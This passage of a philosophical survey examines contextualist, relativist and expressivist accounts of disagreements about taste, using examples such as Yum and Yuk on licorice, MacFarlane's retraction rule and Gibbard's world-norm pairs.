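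Glanzberg makes a good case that it is ordinary for context to supply a standard. His treatment of the roller coaster is less convincing. If the group consists of John and Mary, and each can see how the other is feeling, they have no facts about anyone's enjoyment left to argue about, only how to combine their reactions. If the group is thrill-seekers in general, Lasersohn's survey becomes relevant again. In either case, once the context has fixed the group, the scale and the cut-off, John and Mary cannot both be right. Glanzberg accepts this because he regards faultless disagreement as absurd.

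The two sides have since moved a little closer. In a later paper on the evidence for relativism, Kölbel grants that a sophisticated contextualism can stand up to the evidence, and he thinks the evidence favours the view that either it or relativism is correct. By 2022 Glanzberg was still a contextualist but considered the debate unresolved.

### Taking shared tastes for granted

The philosopher Dan López de Sa tries to keep individual standards and explain the conflict through presupposition, which is information that speakers take for granted. For example, someone who says "It was not John who infected the PC" takes for granted that somebody infected it. As Marques and García-Carpintero describe López de Sa's 2008 proposal, people who use words of taste also take for granted that everyone in the conversation has a similar standard.

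If this presupposition is true, then John's and Mary's claims cannot both be true, even though each concerns only the speaker. If the chili is tasty to John and Mary's standard is like his, then it is tasty to her too, so she is wrong to say that it isn't. The proposal also makes sense of the roller coaster example in Lasersohn's reversed order. John may believe that Mary, being like him, would enjoy the ride if she stopped worrying about the drop.

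Baker (2012), in *Indexical contextualism and the challenges from disagreement*, rejects the proposal that speakers presuppose a shared standard when they use words such as "beautiful". One of his objections applies a test that linguists use to detect presuppositions. If you hear that it was not John who infected the PC, you can reply "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that someone infected the PC." But if a critic says that one restaurant is better than another, it sounds odd to reply "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that we shared taste standards." Marques and García-Carpintero answer that ordinary speakers may not realise that words of taste depend on a standard. If so, they wouldn't recognise a presupposition that they share one, and the test would fail to detect it.

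People who know that they differ present a harder problem. Suppose John and Mary have been eating together for twenty years and have never agreed about chili. The presupposition is false and they both know it, so López de Sa has to count their claims as misplaced. Their claims would not conflict, but they may still feel that they disagree.

People usually stop thinking they disagree once they discover that their dispute rested on a false presupposition. For example, one person might say "He is Scottish" about a man across the room, and another might object because she thinks the remark is about a man they were discussing earlier. Once they clear up the confusion, nobody thinks they disagree about anyone's nationality. Marques and García-Carpintero concede that in disputes of taste, the impression of disagreement can persist. They report that López de Sa agrees and expects the explanation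 to lie in practical matters.

Marques and García-Carpintero quote the philosopher Andy Egan, who objects that contextualists give the wrong advice in such a case. If John and Mary had only been describing their own tastes, each should cheerfully accept what the other said. Egan thinks that John and Mary should instead stop making the claims. Marques and García-Carpintero doubt that ordinary speakers agree with him. Berškytė (2021) examines López de Sa's proposal and another that adds an expressive element to contextualism, and concludes that neither satisfactorily explains what words of taste mean.

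### Noma and Mugaritz

Marques and García-Carpintero build their own account around two experienced food critics. One says that Noma, in Copenhagen, is a better restaurant than Mugaritz, in the Basque Country, and the other says that Mugaritz is better. Both have trained their palates as far as anyone could expect, have judged the food in ideal conditions, and know that their standards differ. If they added "by my present standard" to their claims, each could accept what the other said without taking anything back. Without those words they seem to disagree, and they would still seem to if they had reached their verdicts independently and never spoken to each other.

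Marques and García-Carpintero hold that the critics' claims are compatible and may both be true, and that the remaining disagreement is a conflict between desires. Following a distinction drawn by the philosopher David Lewis, they count desires as conflicting when it is impossible to satisfy them together, whether or not the desires are the same. Two people who both want the last piece of cake are in conflict even though they have the same desire, while someone who wants cake is not in conflict with someone who is full.

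By this test the critics' personal preferences don't conflict, since one can eat at Noma and the other at Mugaritz. Marques and García-Carpintero therefore suggest that the critics have what they call *de nobis* ("about us") desires, which are about the two critics as a group. The first critic wants them both to prefer Noma and the second wants them both to prefer Mugaritz, so no outcome can satisfy both desires.

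Marques and García-Carpintero support the idea with work on cooperation. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose A or B without consulting each other. They receive €100 if both choose A, €10 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. It seems obvious that both should choose A. But if each player asks only "What is best for me, given what the other will do?", the answer is to choose whatever the other chooses, which doesn't rule out B. If they ask "What should we do?", the answer is A. Marques and García-Carpintero think that shared preferences help people to act together in much the same way. For instance, the critics might have to compile a list of the world's fifty best restaurants, which they can't do unless their preferences converge.

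This account has an advantage over López de Sa's because it applies to people who know that they differ. For other words, such as "rich", it predicts that Didi and Naomi's sense of disagreement will normally fade once they understand that they are using different cut-offs, but will persist if they are discussing who ought to pay more tax.

Such desires are more plausible when two critics have a list to write than when two strangers share a tin of sardines. Marques and García-Carpintero reply that people needn't have a particular project in mind. Groups with common evaluations may have coordinated better during human evolution, which would have left people with a general wish for others to share their responses. This is possible, but Ben may be happy for Ana to eat all the sardines and still insist that they aren't tasty.

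The account must also explain why Mary says "No" if John's claim isn't false. Marques and García-Carpintero point to exchanges in which one person says "I like this chilli" and another answers "No, it is too hot". The first speaker has only reported a preference, so "No" evidently doesn't always deny the previous claim. But the second speaker has switched to evaluating the chilli. "No, I don't like it" would be closer to what contextualists think Mary means, and it sounds much worse.

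### Making both speakers wrong

In *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste*, Capraru holds that speakers who disagree about taste are both making claims about a joint standard. Amelie says that bittersweet chocolate is tasty, and Bernoulli says that it is not. By their joint standard, the chocolate is tasty if they both find it tasty and non-tasty if they both find it non-tasty. Since they differ, it is neither, so both claims are false and the speaker who dislikes the food is not automatically right.

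The idea resembles supervaluationism, a theory of vague words on which "He is bald" is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line between bald and not bald. Supervaluationists usually say that borderline claims are neither true nor false. Capraru holds that every claim is either true or false, but that the joint standard yields no verdict in some cases.

He illustrates this with a skating rink. Amelie gives it 10 out of 10 for fun and Bernoulli gives it 6, so their joint verdict is the set {6, 10}. A claim is true if its predicate covers every score in the set. If "above average" covers scores from 5 to 10, either of them can truly call the rink above average. If "really fun" means a score of 10, Amelie's claim that the rink is really fun is false, because it leaves out Bernoulli's 6. Bernoulli's claim that the rink is only OK is also false, because it leaves out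 Amelie's 10.

The model also allows people with different tastes to agree about comparisons. Suppose Amelie gives dark chocolate 4.5 and milk chocolate 1.5, while Bernoulli gives them 8.5 and 6.5. Amelie doesn't much like either and Bernoulli likes both, but "Dark chocolate is tastier than milk chocolate" is true by their joint standard because both score dark chocolate higher.

Capraru includes both the speaker's and the hearer's tastes because true assertions tend to be useful. If a doctor correctly identifies the bacteria in a wound and the recommended antibiotic works, nobody asks why it worked. If the diagnosis was wrong and the patient recovers anyway, we look for a further explanation. Likewise, advice about soup reliably helps a hearer only if it reflects the hearer's tastes. It should also reflect the speaker's tastes, because speakers often act on what others infer from their assertions.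 For example, Xenon tells Xena that spinach is tasty, she infers that it must be tasty with vinaigrette and recommends it to him, and he tries it.

People discussing food often talk as though tastiness had nothing to do with anyone's standard. Capraru thinks this mistake is usually harmless, because friends, families and customers of the same restaurant tend to like similar things, and that it causes trouble only when their tastes differ.

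On this account Amelie and Bernoulli are equally far from the truth, and their claims conflict because they cannot both be true. But they are faultless only in a weak sense, since each has asserted something false. Capraru suggests that Amelie's private belief about chocolate may have different truth conditions from her assertion to Bernoulli, so her belief need not be false too. The account also requires an unusual reading of "not". If it is false that chocolate is tasty by the joint standard, we would expect "Chocolate is not tasty" to be true. To make Bernoulli's claim false as well, Capraru has to read it as the stronger claim that chocolate is non-tasty by that standard. Mary's "No, the chili is not tasty" would then be stronger than a denial of what John said.

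Capraru's joint standards cover only the people in a conversation, so they don't help with disagreements between conversations. Suppose Jeremy says on Sunday that flying kites is fun. On Wednesday Karen, who wasn't there, says he was wrong, and on Thursday Jeremy himself says he was wrong. To explain this, a contextualist might extend the standard to everyone who could ever judge Jeremy's claim, but then almost every claim of taste would be false, because somebody could always dislike the thing. Capraru prefers to dismiss our impressions of such cases because, he says, they matter less to communication than impressions formed within a conversation. He would presumably say the same about Olivia's change of mind. This gives up a lot if we care about criticism, since readers constantly judge the verdicts of people they have never spoken to.

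### Claiming a better standard

Zakkou's superiority approach returns to individual standards and adds a second message. Hannah's sentence means that licorice is tasty by her standard, but by using it she also conveys that her standard is superior. Sarah conveys the same about hers. What they literally say can both be true, but what they convey conflicts, because two standards cannot each be superior to the other. Zakkou classes the second message as pragmatic, meaning that speakers convey it by using the sentence, although it is not part of the sentence's content.

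The approach explains why Sarah would say "No, it isn't" to "Licorice is tasty" but not to "I like licorice", provided that only the first remark conveys a claim to superiority and that "No" can be a response to what somebody conveys. It also doesn't require Hannah and Sarah to have similar tastes, or to want to. Each can know that their tastes differ and still think she has the better palate.

But if Hannah and Sarah disagree about whose standard is superior, at least one of them has conveyed something false. If one standard is superior, only the friend who favors the other is wrong, and an objectivist will ask why the superior standard doesn't decide whether licorice is tasty. If neither is superior, both friends are wrong. A contextualist could say that superiority also depends on a standard, so that each friend's standard is superior when judged by itself. But then their claims don't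 conflict, so the contextualist is again left without a disagreement.

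## The view that truth varies with the standard

In MacFarlane's main example, Yum likes licorice and says "Licorice is tasty", while Yuk, who hates it, answers "No, licorice is not tasty". Relativists hold that Yum affirms the same content that Yuk denies, and that a standard applies only when somebody asks whether that content is true.

Relativists must then say whose standard to use. We could judge Yum's remark by her tastes at the time, by Yuk's tastes, or by her own tastes a year later. The choice makes little difference while she is speaking, but it matters a good deal when she looks back on what she said.

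### Adding a judge

Kaplan's circumstances of evaluation consist of a world and usually a time. Lasersohn adds an individual, whom he calls the judge, so that a content has a truth value for each combination ⟨u, t, w⟩ of a judge u, a time t and a world w. Slightly simplified, his clauses for licorice are:

- "Licorice is tasty" is true at ⟨u, t, w⟩ if and only if licorice is one of the things that "tasty" applies to at t in w with u as the judge.
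- "Licorice is tasty for Yum" is true at ⟨u, t, w⟩ if and only if "Licorice is tasty" is true at ⟨Yum, t, w⟩.
- "Licorice is not tasty" is true at ⟨u, t, w⟩ if and only if "Licorice is tasty" is not true at ⟨u, t, w⟩.

In "Licorice is tasty for Yum", the words "for Yum" make Yum the judge, whichever judge we started with. The sentence is therefore true whoever the judge is, and Yuk can agree with it. Without those words, "Licorice is tasty" is true with Yum as the judge and false with Yuk. Lasersohn requires predicates such as "contains pork" to apply to the same things for every judge, so the choice of judge doesn't affect whether claims of that sort are true.

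In this system, two contents contradict each other if no combination of judge, time and world makes both true. Yum's and Yuk's claims contradict each other because any judge who makes one true makes the other false. Yet each claim is true when its speaker is the judge. Simple contextualists could explain why each claim is true for its speaker, but not why the two claims contradict each other.

The system also helps explain why "tasty" and "tasty for me" are so easy to confuse. If Yum judges for herself, she believes that licorice is tasty exactly when she believes it is tasty for her. The two claims still differ in content, because Yuk can reject the claim that licorice is tasty and accept that it is tasty for Yum.

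Lasersohn says that nothing about the situation in which Yum speaks picks out a single judge of her remark. Anybody could be the judge, including people who never hear it. He rejects the simple rule that the judge is always the speaker because it would make each remark about taste true or false once and for all, and he wants to keep its truth subjective.

People mostly judge from their own standpoint, which Lasersohn calls an autocentric perspective. Sometimes they take up somebody else's, an exocentric perspective. If John wants Mary to go bowling and says "Come on! It'll be fun!", he is speaking from Mary's standpoint, or perhaps for both of them, so his own enjoyment isn't enough to make the claim true. If he says "Bowling is fun", he is giving his own opinion and hoping that her tastes are similar. If he asks her on a roller coaster, "Is this fun?", he wants an answer by her standard,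 even though he would have used his own to say "This is fun".

A person can also take nobody's side, which Lasersohn calls an acentric perspective. From that perspective, "Licorice is tasty" has a content but no truth value, and nobody is justified in asserting or denying it. Lasersohn therefore has only a modest answer to what Yum and Yuk would be disagreeing about, which is that nobody can consistently accept both claims from a single standpoint. He grants that such disagreements are in some sense "without substance" and that the idea needs more explanation.

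Some philosophers object that a content that doesn't include a standard is only part of a thought. They appeal to Gottlob Frege, who held that "The total number of inhabitants of the German Empire is 52 000 000" doesn't express a complete thought without a date. MacFarlane replies that this objection would make ordinary beliefs incomplete too. Suppose Sam believes that it is 0°C at the foot of the Eiffel Tower at noon on a certain day. Whether he is right depends on the weather in the world he lives in. But that world isn't part of what he believes, since he could have had the same belief if history had gone differently. So a belief can be complete without specifying everything its correctness depends on.

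This answers the general charge of incompleteness, but it doesn't show that tastes are among the things a belief can leave open. Kaplan told MacFarlane that he would admit times and places, but not tastes, as features of a circumstance, because he considers tastes too subjective. Kölbel also notes a difference between tastes and worlds that matters for disagreement, which is that two people who talk to each other are always in the same world but may have different tastes.

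### Mistakes by one's own standard

Kölbel thinks this difference makes faultless disagreement possible, provided that we also change the principle (T) that it is a mistake to believe something untrue. He first considers limiting (T) to subjects such as chairs, on which competent thinkers must agree. That would leave discretionary contents, on which competent thinkers need not agree, without any rule about truth, even though people can make mistakes about them too.

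What discretionary contents need is a rule that can give different people different verdicts. Kölbel calls the standard appropriate to a person that person's perspective, and he treats it as a function that assigns truth values to contents. For the sake of uniformity he then applies one rule to every subject:

(TR) It is a mistake to believe what is not true in one's own perspective.

Replacing (T) with (TR) blocks the proof that somebody is always wrong. By (T), Yuk is mistaken if licorice is tasty, but by (TR) he is mistaken only if his belief is untrue in his own perspective, which the proof does not establish. The same goes for Yum if licorice is not tasty.

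Kölbel says that people can't simply choose a convenient perspective, because the rules for correctly forming beliefs limit which perspective a person can have. For instance, it may be a mistake to believe that a food is tasty if it tends to cause a certain emotional response in you, perhaps disgust. If so, nobody who responds to anchovies that way has a perspective in which anchovies are tasty. For chairs, the rules don't allow perspectives to differ, so (TR) and (T) are equivalent.

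So (TR) leaves open whether people share a standard on a given subject. Someone who thought everyone had the same perspective on cruelty could accept (TR) and still insist that one party to any dispute about cruelty is mistaken. To apply (TR), we first have to know which rules govern the word in question, and Kölbel's paper only sketches the rules for "tasty".

### Whose standard makes an assertion accurate

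(TR) covers Yum's belief for as long as she holds it. It doesn't settle how Yuk, or Yum herself a year later, should judge the remark she made. To deal with this, MacFarlane separates the context of use, in which Yum speaks, from the context of assessment, in which somebody considers whether what she said was right. He also separates the truth of a content from the accuracy of a particular assertion or belief. If c₁ is the context of use and c₂ the context of assessment, two views are possible:

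- Nonindexical contextualism: the assertion in c₁ is accurate, as assessed from c₂, if and only if its content is true in the world of c₁ by the standard of the speaker in c₁.
- Relativism: the assertion in c₁ is accurate, as assessed from c₂, if and only if its content is true in the world of c₁ by the standard of the assessor in c₂.

Nonindexical contextualists and relativists agree that Yum affirms and Yuk denies the same content, and that this content can be true by one standard and false by another. They disagree about whose tastes determine whether Yum's assertion is accurate. Nonindexical contextualists always use the tastes Yum had when she made the assertion, so it is accurate no matter who assesses it. Relativists use the tastes of whoever is assessing it, so it is accurate as assessed by Yum at the time, but inaccurate as assessed by Yuk, or by Yum a year later if her tastes have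 changed.

Many philosophers call any view relativist if it makes the truth of contents depend on tastes. For MacFarlane, in *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, the interesting distinction is whether a view lets the truth of a single assertion depend on who assesses it. He calls this dependence assessment sensitivity. He reads Lasersohn as accepting it, because Lasersohn makes the judge depend partly on the assessor's situation. Kölbel's position is harder to classify, since a nonindexical contextualist could accept (TR) as it stands.

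The difference between the two views is hard to detect in ordinary talk about truth. MacFarlane argues that when people call what somebody said "true", they are describing its content, and that the word obeys the equivalence schema. For example, it is true that licorice is tasty if and only if licorice is tasty. A year later Yum no longer thinks that licorice is tasty, so she should call what she said false, and both views predict that she will. Nonindexical contextualists have to add that her assertion was still accurate.

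That sounds odd, but something similar may happen with time. Suppose "It is noon" has the same content all day, and this content changes from true to false. If you say "It is noon" at noon, the content is false by three o'clock, but you don't need to take it back. Nonindexical contextualists think Yum is in the same position with licorice. Relativists disagree, and they need to explain what she should do differently.

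### Asserting and taking back

MacFarlane thinks the hardest question for relativists is what we are supposed to do with a definition of "true as assessed from c₂", since the definition tells us little until we know. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A Martian who learned which chess positions count as wins for White, but believed that players try to avoid them, could recognise a win without understanding what winning is. Likewise, somebody who could sort true sentences from false ones, but believed that speakers try to avoid the true ones, would not understand truth. Objectivists and contextualists therefore also have to connect truth with what speakers do.

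The usual connection between truth and assertion is a rule that we should assert only what is true. If truth depends on the assessor, it is unclear which assessor Yum has to satisfy. If she had to satisfy all of them, she could never say anything about licorice, and if one were enough, she could say almost anything. Requiring her to satisfy a majority would be arbitrary, and there may be infinitely many possible assessors to count. Saying that the rule itself varies with the assessor doesn't help, because we would understand such a rule only if we already understood relative truth. MacFarlane compares it to a single televised pass in a football match that is legal as assessed from America but not as assessed from Australia.

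He concludes that a speaker should satisfy the standard she has when she speaks:

Reflexive Truth Rule: a speaker in c₁ may assert p only if p is true as used in c₁ and assessed from c₁.

Yum can follow this rule, and it gives her assertion a clear aim. But nonindexical contextualists can follow it too. When Yum speaks, she is both the speaker and the assessor, so relativism and nonindexical contextualism permit exactly the same assertions. MacFarlane shows that every relativist theory has a nonrelativist counterpart that permits the same assertions. The context of assessment then seems to make no difference, and he notes that some philosophers, including Gareth Evans, have concluded that talk of relative truth is incoherent.

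MacFarlane's answer is that we also have rules for taking assertions back. Someone who says "I take that back" cancels the effects of an earlier speech act. To retract a question is to release the other person from having to answer it, and to retract an offer is to withdraw a permission. After retracting an assertion, a speaker no longer has to defend it, and other people may no longer rely on her word for it. Retraction always involves two contexts, the one in which she made the assertion and the one in which she is considering whether to withdraw it. This gives the context of assessment something to do:

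Under the Retraction Rule, a speaker in context c₂ must retract an assertion of p she made earlier in context c₁ if p is not true as used in c₁ and assessed from c₂, unless she has already retracted it.

With both rules in place, the views differ in what they require. The table compares them with a simple form of contextualism, according to which Yum's remark means that licorice is tasty to her at the time.

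| | Simple contextualism | Nonindexical contextualism | Relativism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content of Yum's remark true, as judged by Yum at the time? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As judged by Yuk? | Yes | No | No |
| As judged by Yum a year later? | Yes | No | No |
| Is Yum's assertion accurate, as judged by Yum at the time? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As judged by Yuk? | Yes | Yes | No |
| As judged by Yum a year later? | Yes | Yes | No |
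| Is Yuk's denial accurate, as judged by Yum at the time? | Yes | Yes | No |
| As judged by Yuk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As judged by Yum a year later? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May Yum assert at the time that licorice is tasty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must Yum retract a year later? | No | No | Yes |

Yuk never has to retract on any of these views, because he goes on disliking licorice.

The Retraction Rule applies only to speech. MacFarlane illustrates why with two men in an Italian garden. Alberto plants flags that read "Viola is the loveliest woman on earth", while Bernardo carries one flag with the same words. When they both see Cynthia and change their minds, Bernardo only has to repaint his flag, but Alberto must also pull up all the flags he has planted. Assertions are like Alberto's flags and beliefs are like Bernardo's. Once Yum stops believing that licorice is tasty, she has no old belief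 left to withdraw. If she had kept her opinion to herself, relativists and nonindexical contextualists would have given her the same advice throughout.

Relativists therefore ask Yum to withdraw something that she had every right to say. The philosopher Philip Percival is puzzled by how we can believe that a speaker did just what his language required and also that we may force him to withdraw his remark. MacFarlane replies that a retraction needn't be an admission of fault. Suppose you have good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and you say so. Then Aunt Sally rings to say that he has broken his leg. You take back what you said, but nobody can blame you for having said it.

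A more extreme example in the *Précis* concerns the word "might". Before a birth, somebody says that the baby might be a boy. If the baby is a girl, MacFarlane thinks the speaker should retract this, even though it was proper to say. He accepts that we may wonder why anybody would make assertions they will very probably have to take back, and he answers by appealing to the purposes such assertions serve.

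Uncle Jack's case shows that a speaker may need to retract an assertion she was not at fault for making, and MacFarlane claims no more than that for it. It is a weaker guide to Yum's case, because in Uncle Jack's case your evidence about lunch pointed to something that did not happen, whereas Yum did enjoy licorice, and nothing she has learned since casts doubt on that.

### Whether Yum and Yuk still disagree

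Frege thought that relativists would lose the conflict they were trying to explain. If an opinion were true only for the person who held it, he wrote, different people's opinions wouldn't contradict one another, and a consistent relativist would have no right to contradict anybody. (He was himself a contextualist about beauty, and held that the sense of "This rose is beautiful" depends on who is speaking.)

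Relativists can reply that Yum and Yuk affirm and deny the same content, but this doesn't guarantee that they disagree if the content's truth value can change. Another case about time shows why. Suppose that "It is raining in Boston" has the same content every day, and that Janet rejected it two weeks ago while Bill accepted it two days ago. Janet rejected exactly what Bill accepted, but if the weather had changed in between, both were right and they have nothing to argue about. MacFarlane takes the case from Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, who use it to argue that people don't believe contents of this kind.

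If nonindexical contextualists are right, Yum and Yuk are in much the same position as Janet and Bill. Each has made an assertion that is accurate by the standard that applies to it, and anybody can see this. On MacFarlane's view, a person has to assess both assertions by one standard. Yuk uses his own standard and finds his assertion accurate and Yum's inaccurate, while Yum at the time finds the reverse. Both assertions are never accurate from the same context of assessment, so relativists can explain why each treats the other as wrong.

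This is a good reply to Frege, but it makes it harder to be even-handed. In *Assessment-Sensitivity: The Manifestation Challenge*, Wright (2016) imagines that Tim finds stewed rhubarb delicious and Paul does not. An onlooker would like to say that neither is making any kind of mistake. On MacFarlane's view, she must assess both judgements by her own taste. This restores the conflict between them, but it also means she can't call both accurate. She can still say, on his view, that Tim and Paul have both followed the rules for making and retracting assertions. A nonindexical contextualist can say that both speak truly, which Wright thinks is closer to the popular idea that there is "your truth" and "my truth".

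The conflict also gives Yuk very little power to correct Yum. As long as she likes licorice, she may stand by what she said, even though it is inaccurate from his point of view. He can't oblige her to retract it by telling her something new about licorice, unless that puts her off the taste. In a dispute about the age of the earth, by contrast, evidence that shows a claim is false from one person's point of view shows it is false from everyone's. MacFarlane concedes that disputes of taste are weaker in this respect, and he distinguishes several kinds of disagreement instead of asking which is real.

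He also considers a rule that would permit people to reject one another's assertions when these are inaccurate by the assessor's standard. He leaves it out because rejecting is less clearly a speech act than retracting is, and because the Retraction Rule is enough to distinguish the theories. The extra rule would permit Yuk to object but would not require Yum to concede.

The philosopher Diana Raffman questions whether people object in this way. She denies that "No, it isn't" or "You're mistaken" would be an appropriate answer to "Licorice is tasty". MacFarlane, in *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright*, concedes that such answers can be inappropriate in several ways, such as being too harsh or confrontational. But a reply can be rude and still deny what the other person said, so its rudeness doesn't show that the two speakers agree.

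### What speakers would do if truth were relative

Wright accepts that relativists and nonindexical contextualists make different predictions about retraction. He doubts that retraction could show that truth is relative, because people also retract assertions that have nothing to do with taste. In one example, two climbers on a misty ridge in Skye's Cuillin mountains see a large peak ahead, and one says that it could be the summit. Later, the same climber learns from a map that the summit isn't visible from where they were standing, and says "I was wrong". Wright suggests that a contextualist can explain this simply, since the climber has lost the reason for making the claim, and people withdraw claims when they lose their reasons for them.

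Yum's case ought to be different. If truth is relative to the assessor, she should retract even though her original reason, that she liked the taste, wasn't misleading. Wright argues that something in the way people retract would have to reveal this difference, and he can't see what it would be. The difference would be easy to find if ordinary speakers had separate words for "true by my standard" and "correct by yours". But they have only "true", and MacFarlane himself says that this word works the same way on both theories.

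Yum could come close to what Wright wants by saying "I take it back, licorice isn't tasty, though there was nothing wrong with my palate last year". She would be explaining her retraction by a change in her tastes rather than a discovery about licorice. This would count against an objectivist who expected her to admit an earlier mistake. Experiments would have to establish whether people do say such things.

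Retraction by itself gives relativists no advantage over objectivists, who also expect Yum to take back a claim she now believes is false. To rule out objectivism, MacFarlane needs a separate argument, such as his charge that it makes people chauvinists about their own palates. Wright doesn't think needing one is a serious problem in the case of taste, since few people will mind giving up objectivism there. He is more concerned about a rival view he calls minimalism.

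Minimalists explain "tasty" without any special kind of truth, by describing when people may call something tasty, when they should withdraw the claim, and what purpose the practice serves. Wright compares "This pâté is delicious" with "I like this pâté". Someone who enjoys the pâté may say either, but some reasons would require her to withdraw only the first. She may have just cleaned her teeth or had a dental anaesthetic, nobody else may like the pâté, her own liking may not last, or somebody may ask whether she knows how farmers treat the geese. Wright thinks these reasons reflect an interest in responses to food that are stable, shareable and morally acceptable. He asks what would be left for relative truth to explain once we have such a description.

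These reasons are not equally convincing. In Lasersohn's example, John enjoys cataloguing his paper clips and can say "This is fun!" while knowing that nobody else would enjoy it. If "delicious" works like "fun", someone who praises the pâté needn't withdraw her praise when she learns that other people dislike it. But Wright offers his list only as a rough illustration, and a minimalist could drop that item and keep the rest.

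The relevant item for Yum is that a liking may not last. It means a minimalist can predict, as MacFarlane does, that she will take back her praise of licorice, so her case as it stands is not evidence for one view over the other. It might be if her liking for licorice came and went every few months. MacFarlane's rules would then allow her to call it tasty each time she liked it and require her to retract each time she didn't. A minimalist who follows Wright would expect her to notice the pattern after a while and say only whether she liked licorice that day.

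## The views that disputes express attitudes or negotiate standards

Expressivists hold that a dispute about value is mainly a clash of likes, preferences or plans. People can oppose one another in what they want as well as in what they believe. Expressivists therefore reject the starting point shared by objectivists, contextualists and relativists, who all treat "Licorice is tasty" as a claim that is true or false, even if some of them let its truth vary from person to person.

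The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave this idea its standard form in the 1930s and 1940s. Two people disagree in belief if their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude if one favours something the other opposes, so that they cannot both be satisfied, and at least one has a motive to change or question the other's attitude.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are ordering a single large dish for a party, and Ana wants sardines while Ben wants something else. They agree about what the sardines cost, how the cook prepares them and how many of the guests like them. They also agree that Ana enjoys sardines and Ben doesn't. Neither has any information to offer the other, so they do not disagree in belief, but they still can't both get what they want. When Ana says "Sardines are tasty", she is pressing Ben to share her preference.

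Stevenson recognised that attitudes often depend on beliefs. If Ben opposes the sardines only because he thinks a guest is allergic to fish, a phone call to the guest may change his mind. But if they still want different things once they agree about all the facts, the facts cannot settle the dispute, and Ana can only try to persuade him.

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe Stevenson's motive for the view. He thought people must be able to disagree sensibly about whether something is good, and they could not do so if "good" merely reported each speaker's own approval. Contextualists later faced the same objection about "tasty".

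### Whether attitudes can contradict each other

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer also held that evaluative remarks express feelings, but unlike Stevenson, he concluded that people never really dispute about questions of value. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, Ayer thought, neither has said anything that the other could contradict. He admitted that this sounded paradoxical but accepted it. When people seem to dispute about value, he thought, they are arguing about some related fact, such as whether thrift makes people better off. So Ayer would say that Ana and Ben had nothing left to dispute once they agreed about the sardines, while Stevenson would say that they still disagreed in attitude.

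Ayer's view makes it hard to understand how people reason about value. Barry Smith's wine critics, for example, reasoned from "if this Burgundy is delicious, so is the other one" and "the other one isn't" to "this one isn't". If these sentences only express feelings, it is unclear why anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion.

Simon Blackburn, another British expressivist, tried to explain the logic in terms of attitudes. On his approach, a critic who accepts the conditional commits herself to not admiring this wine without admiring the other. If she goes on admiring only this wine, she breaks that commitment. Her fault resembles that of someone who makes plans she cannot carry out together.

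The American philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a more systematic method. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he represents a judgement by a set of pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a complete way the world might be and n is a complete system of norms. To judge something is to rule out some of the pairs. We can apply the method to taste by putting a standard of taste in place of the norms. If the critics agree about all the facts, only the standard can vary, and there are four possibilities for the two wines:

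- both wines are delicious;
- only this wine is delicious;
- only the other wine is delicious;
- neither wine is delicious.

The conditional rules out the possibility that only this wine is delicious. The judgement that the other wine isn't delicious rules out the two possibilities in which it is. The only remaining possibility is that neither wine is delicious, so the conclusion follows.

The method also gives Ana and Ben something to disagree about. Ana rules out every standard on which sardines are not tasty and Ben rules out all the others, so no standard is compatible with both judgements. Gibbard's pairs closely resemble Lasersohn's combinations of a judge and a world, but Gibbard uses them to track which states of mind are consistent with each other. He explains those states as accepting norms or, in later work, as making plans. He doesn't first have to say what would make Ana's judgement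 true.

### Kölbel's proof without truth

Expressivists objected to the proof that somebody is always wrong because it applies the word "true" to claims about taste. Kölbel replies that they face a dilemma. If they follow Ayer, they have no disagreement, and therefore no faultless disagreement. If they follow Blackburn and let evaluative judgements obey ordinary logic, he can restate the proof without mentioning truth. He replaces the principle (T), that it is a mistake to believe what is not true, with:

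(T*) If not-p, then it is a mistake to believe that p.

The earlier proof then works without the equivalence schema. If sardines are tasty, then it is not the case that they are not tasty, so by (T*) Ben has made a mistake. If they are not tasty, then by (T*) Ana has made a mistake. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

Switching to intuitionistic logic doesn't help, because Kölbel's other proof, which used reductio, also has a version that doesn't mention truth. He thinks sophisticated expressivists will surely want to accept (T*).

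Expressivists could accept the conclusion that either Ana or Ben is mistaken, and try to explain why it matters so little. On their view, to call Ben's judgement a mistake is to take a stand against it. The conclusion would then mean only that anyone who takes a side on sardines must oppose either Ana or Ben, not that one of them had overlooked some fact about sardines. But these expressivists would still have to give up the claim that neither party is mistaken, as Wright did when he turned to intuitionism.

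A better answer is to reject (T*) for matters of taste. If calling a belief a mistake expresses an attitude, then accepting (T*) on some subject amounts to a policy of opposing anyone who disagrees with you about it, whichever side you take. Most people have such a policy about cruelty, but they needn't have one about sardines, since Ben can dislike sardines without minding that Ana enjoys them. Without (T*), the proof cannot show that either of them has made a mistake.

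This has the awkward consequence that Ben would be entitled to say "Sardines aren't tasty, Ana thinks they are, and she isn't making a mistake". Kölbel doesn't want to allow that it is sometimes no mistake to believe that sardines are tasty when they are not. The expressivist can reply that Ben is expressing dislike of sardines and tolerance of Ana's liking for them, which are compatible attitudes. His remark sounds odd because people who want to express both usually say "I don't like them, but Ana does".

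An expressivist who takes this view still needs a rule about mistakes, because Ana would be wrong to call sardines tasty if she had confused them with something else. The obvious candidate is that it is a mistake to judge a food tasty if you wouldn't like it on a proper trial. This is very close to Kölbel's principle (TR), that it is a mistake to believe what isn't true in one's own perspective. So the expressivist can escape the proof, but gives Ana and Ben much the same advice as a relativist.

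### Refusing to share a perspective

Expressive-Relativism, a hybrid view from 2022, combines a relativist account of truth with an expressivist account of disagreement. Its proponents accept Frege's complaint that, if relativism is true, different people's opinions don't contradict each other. Lasersohn had replied that Yum's and Yuk's claims can't both be true relative to the same judge, but Expressive-Relativists think this shows only that one person can't accept both. They therefore say that contents contradict each other only relative to a particular judge, and that Yum and Yuk don't contradict each other.

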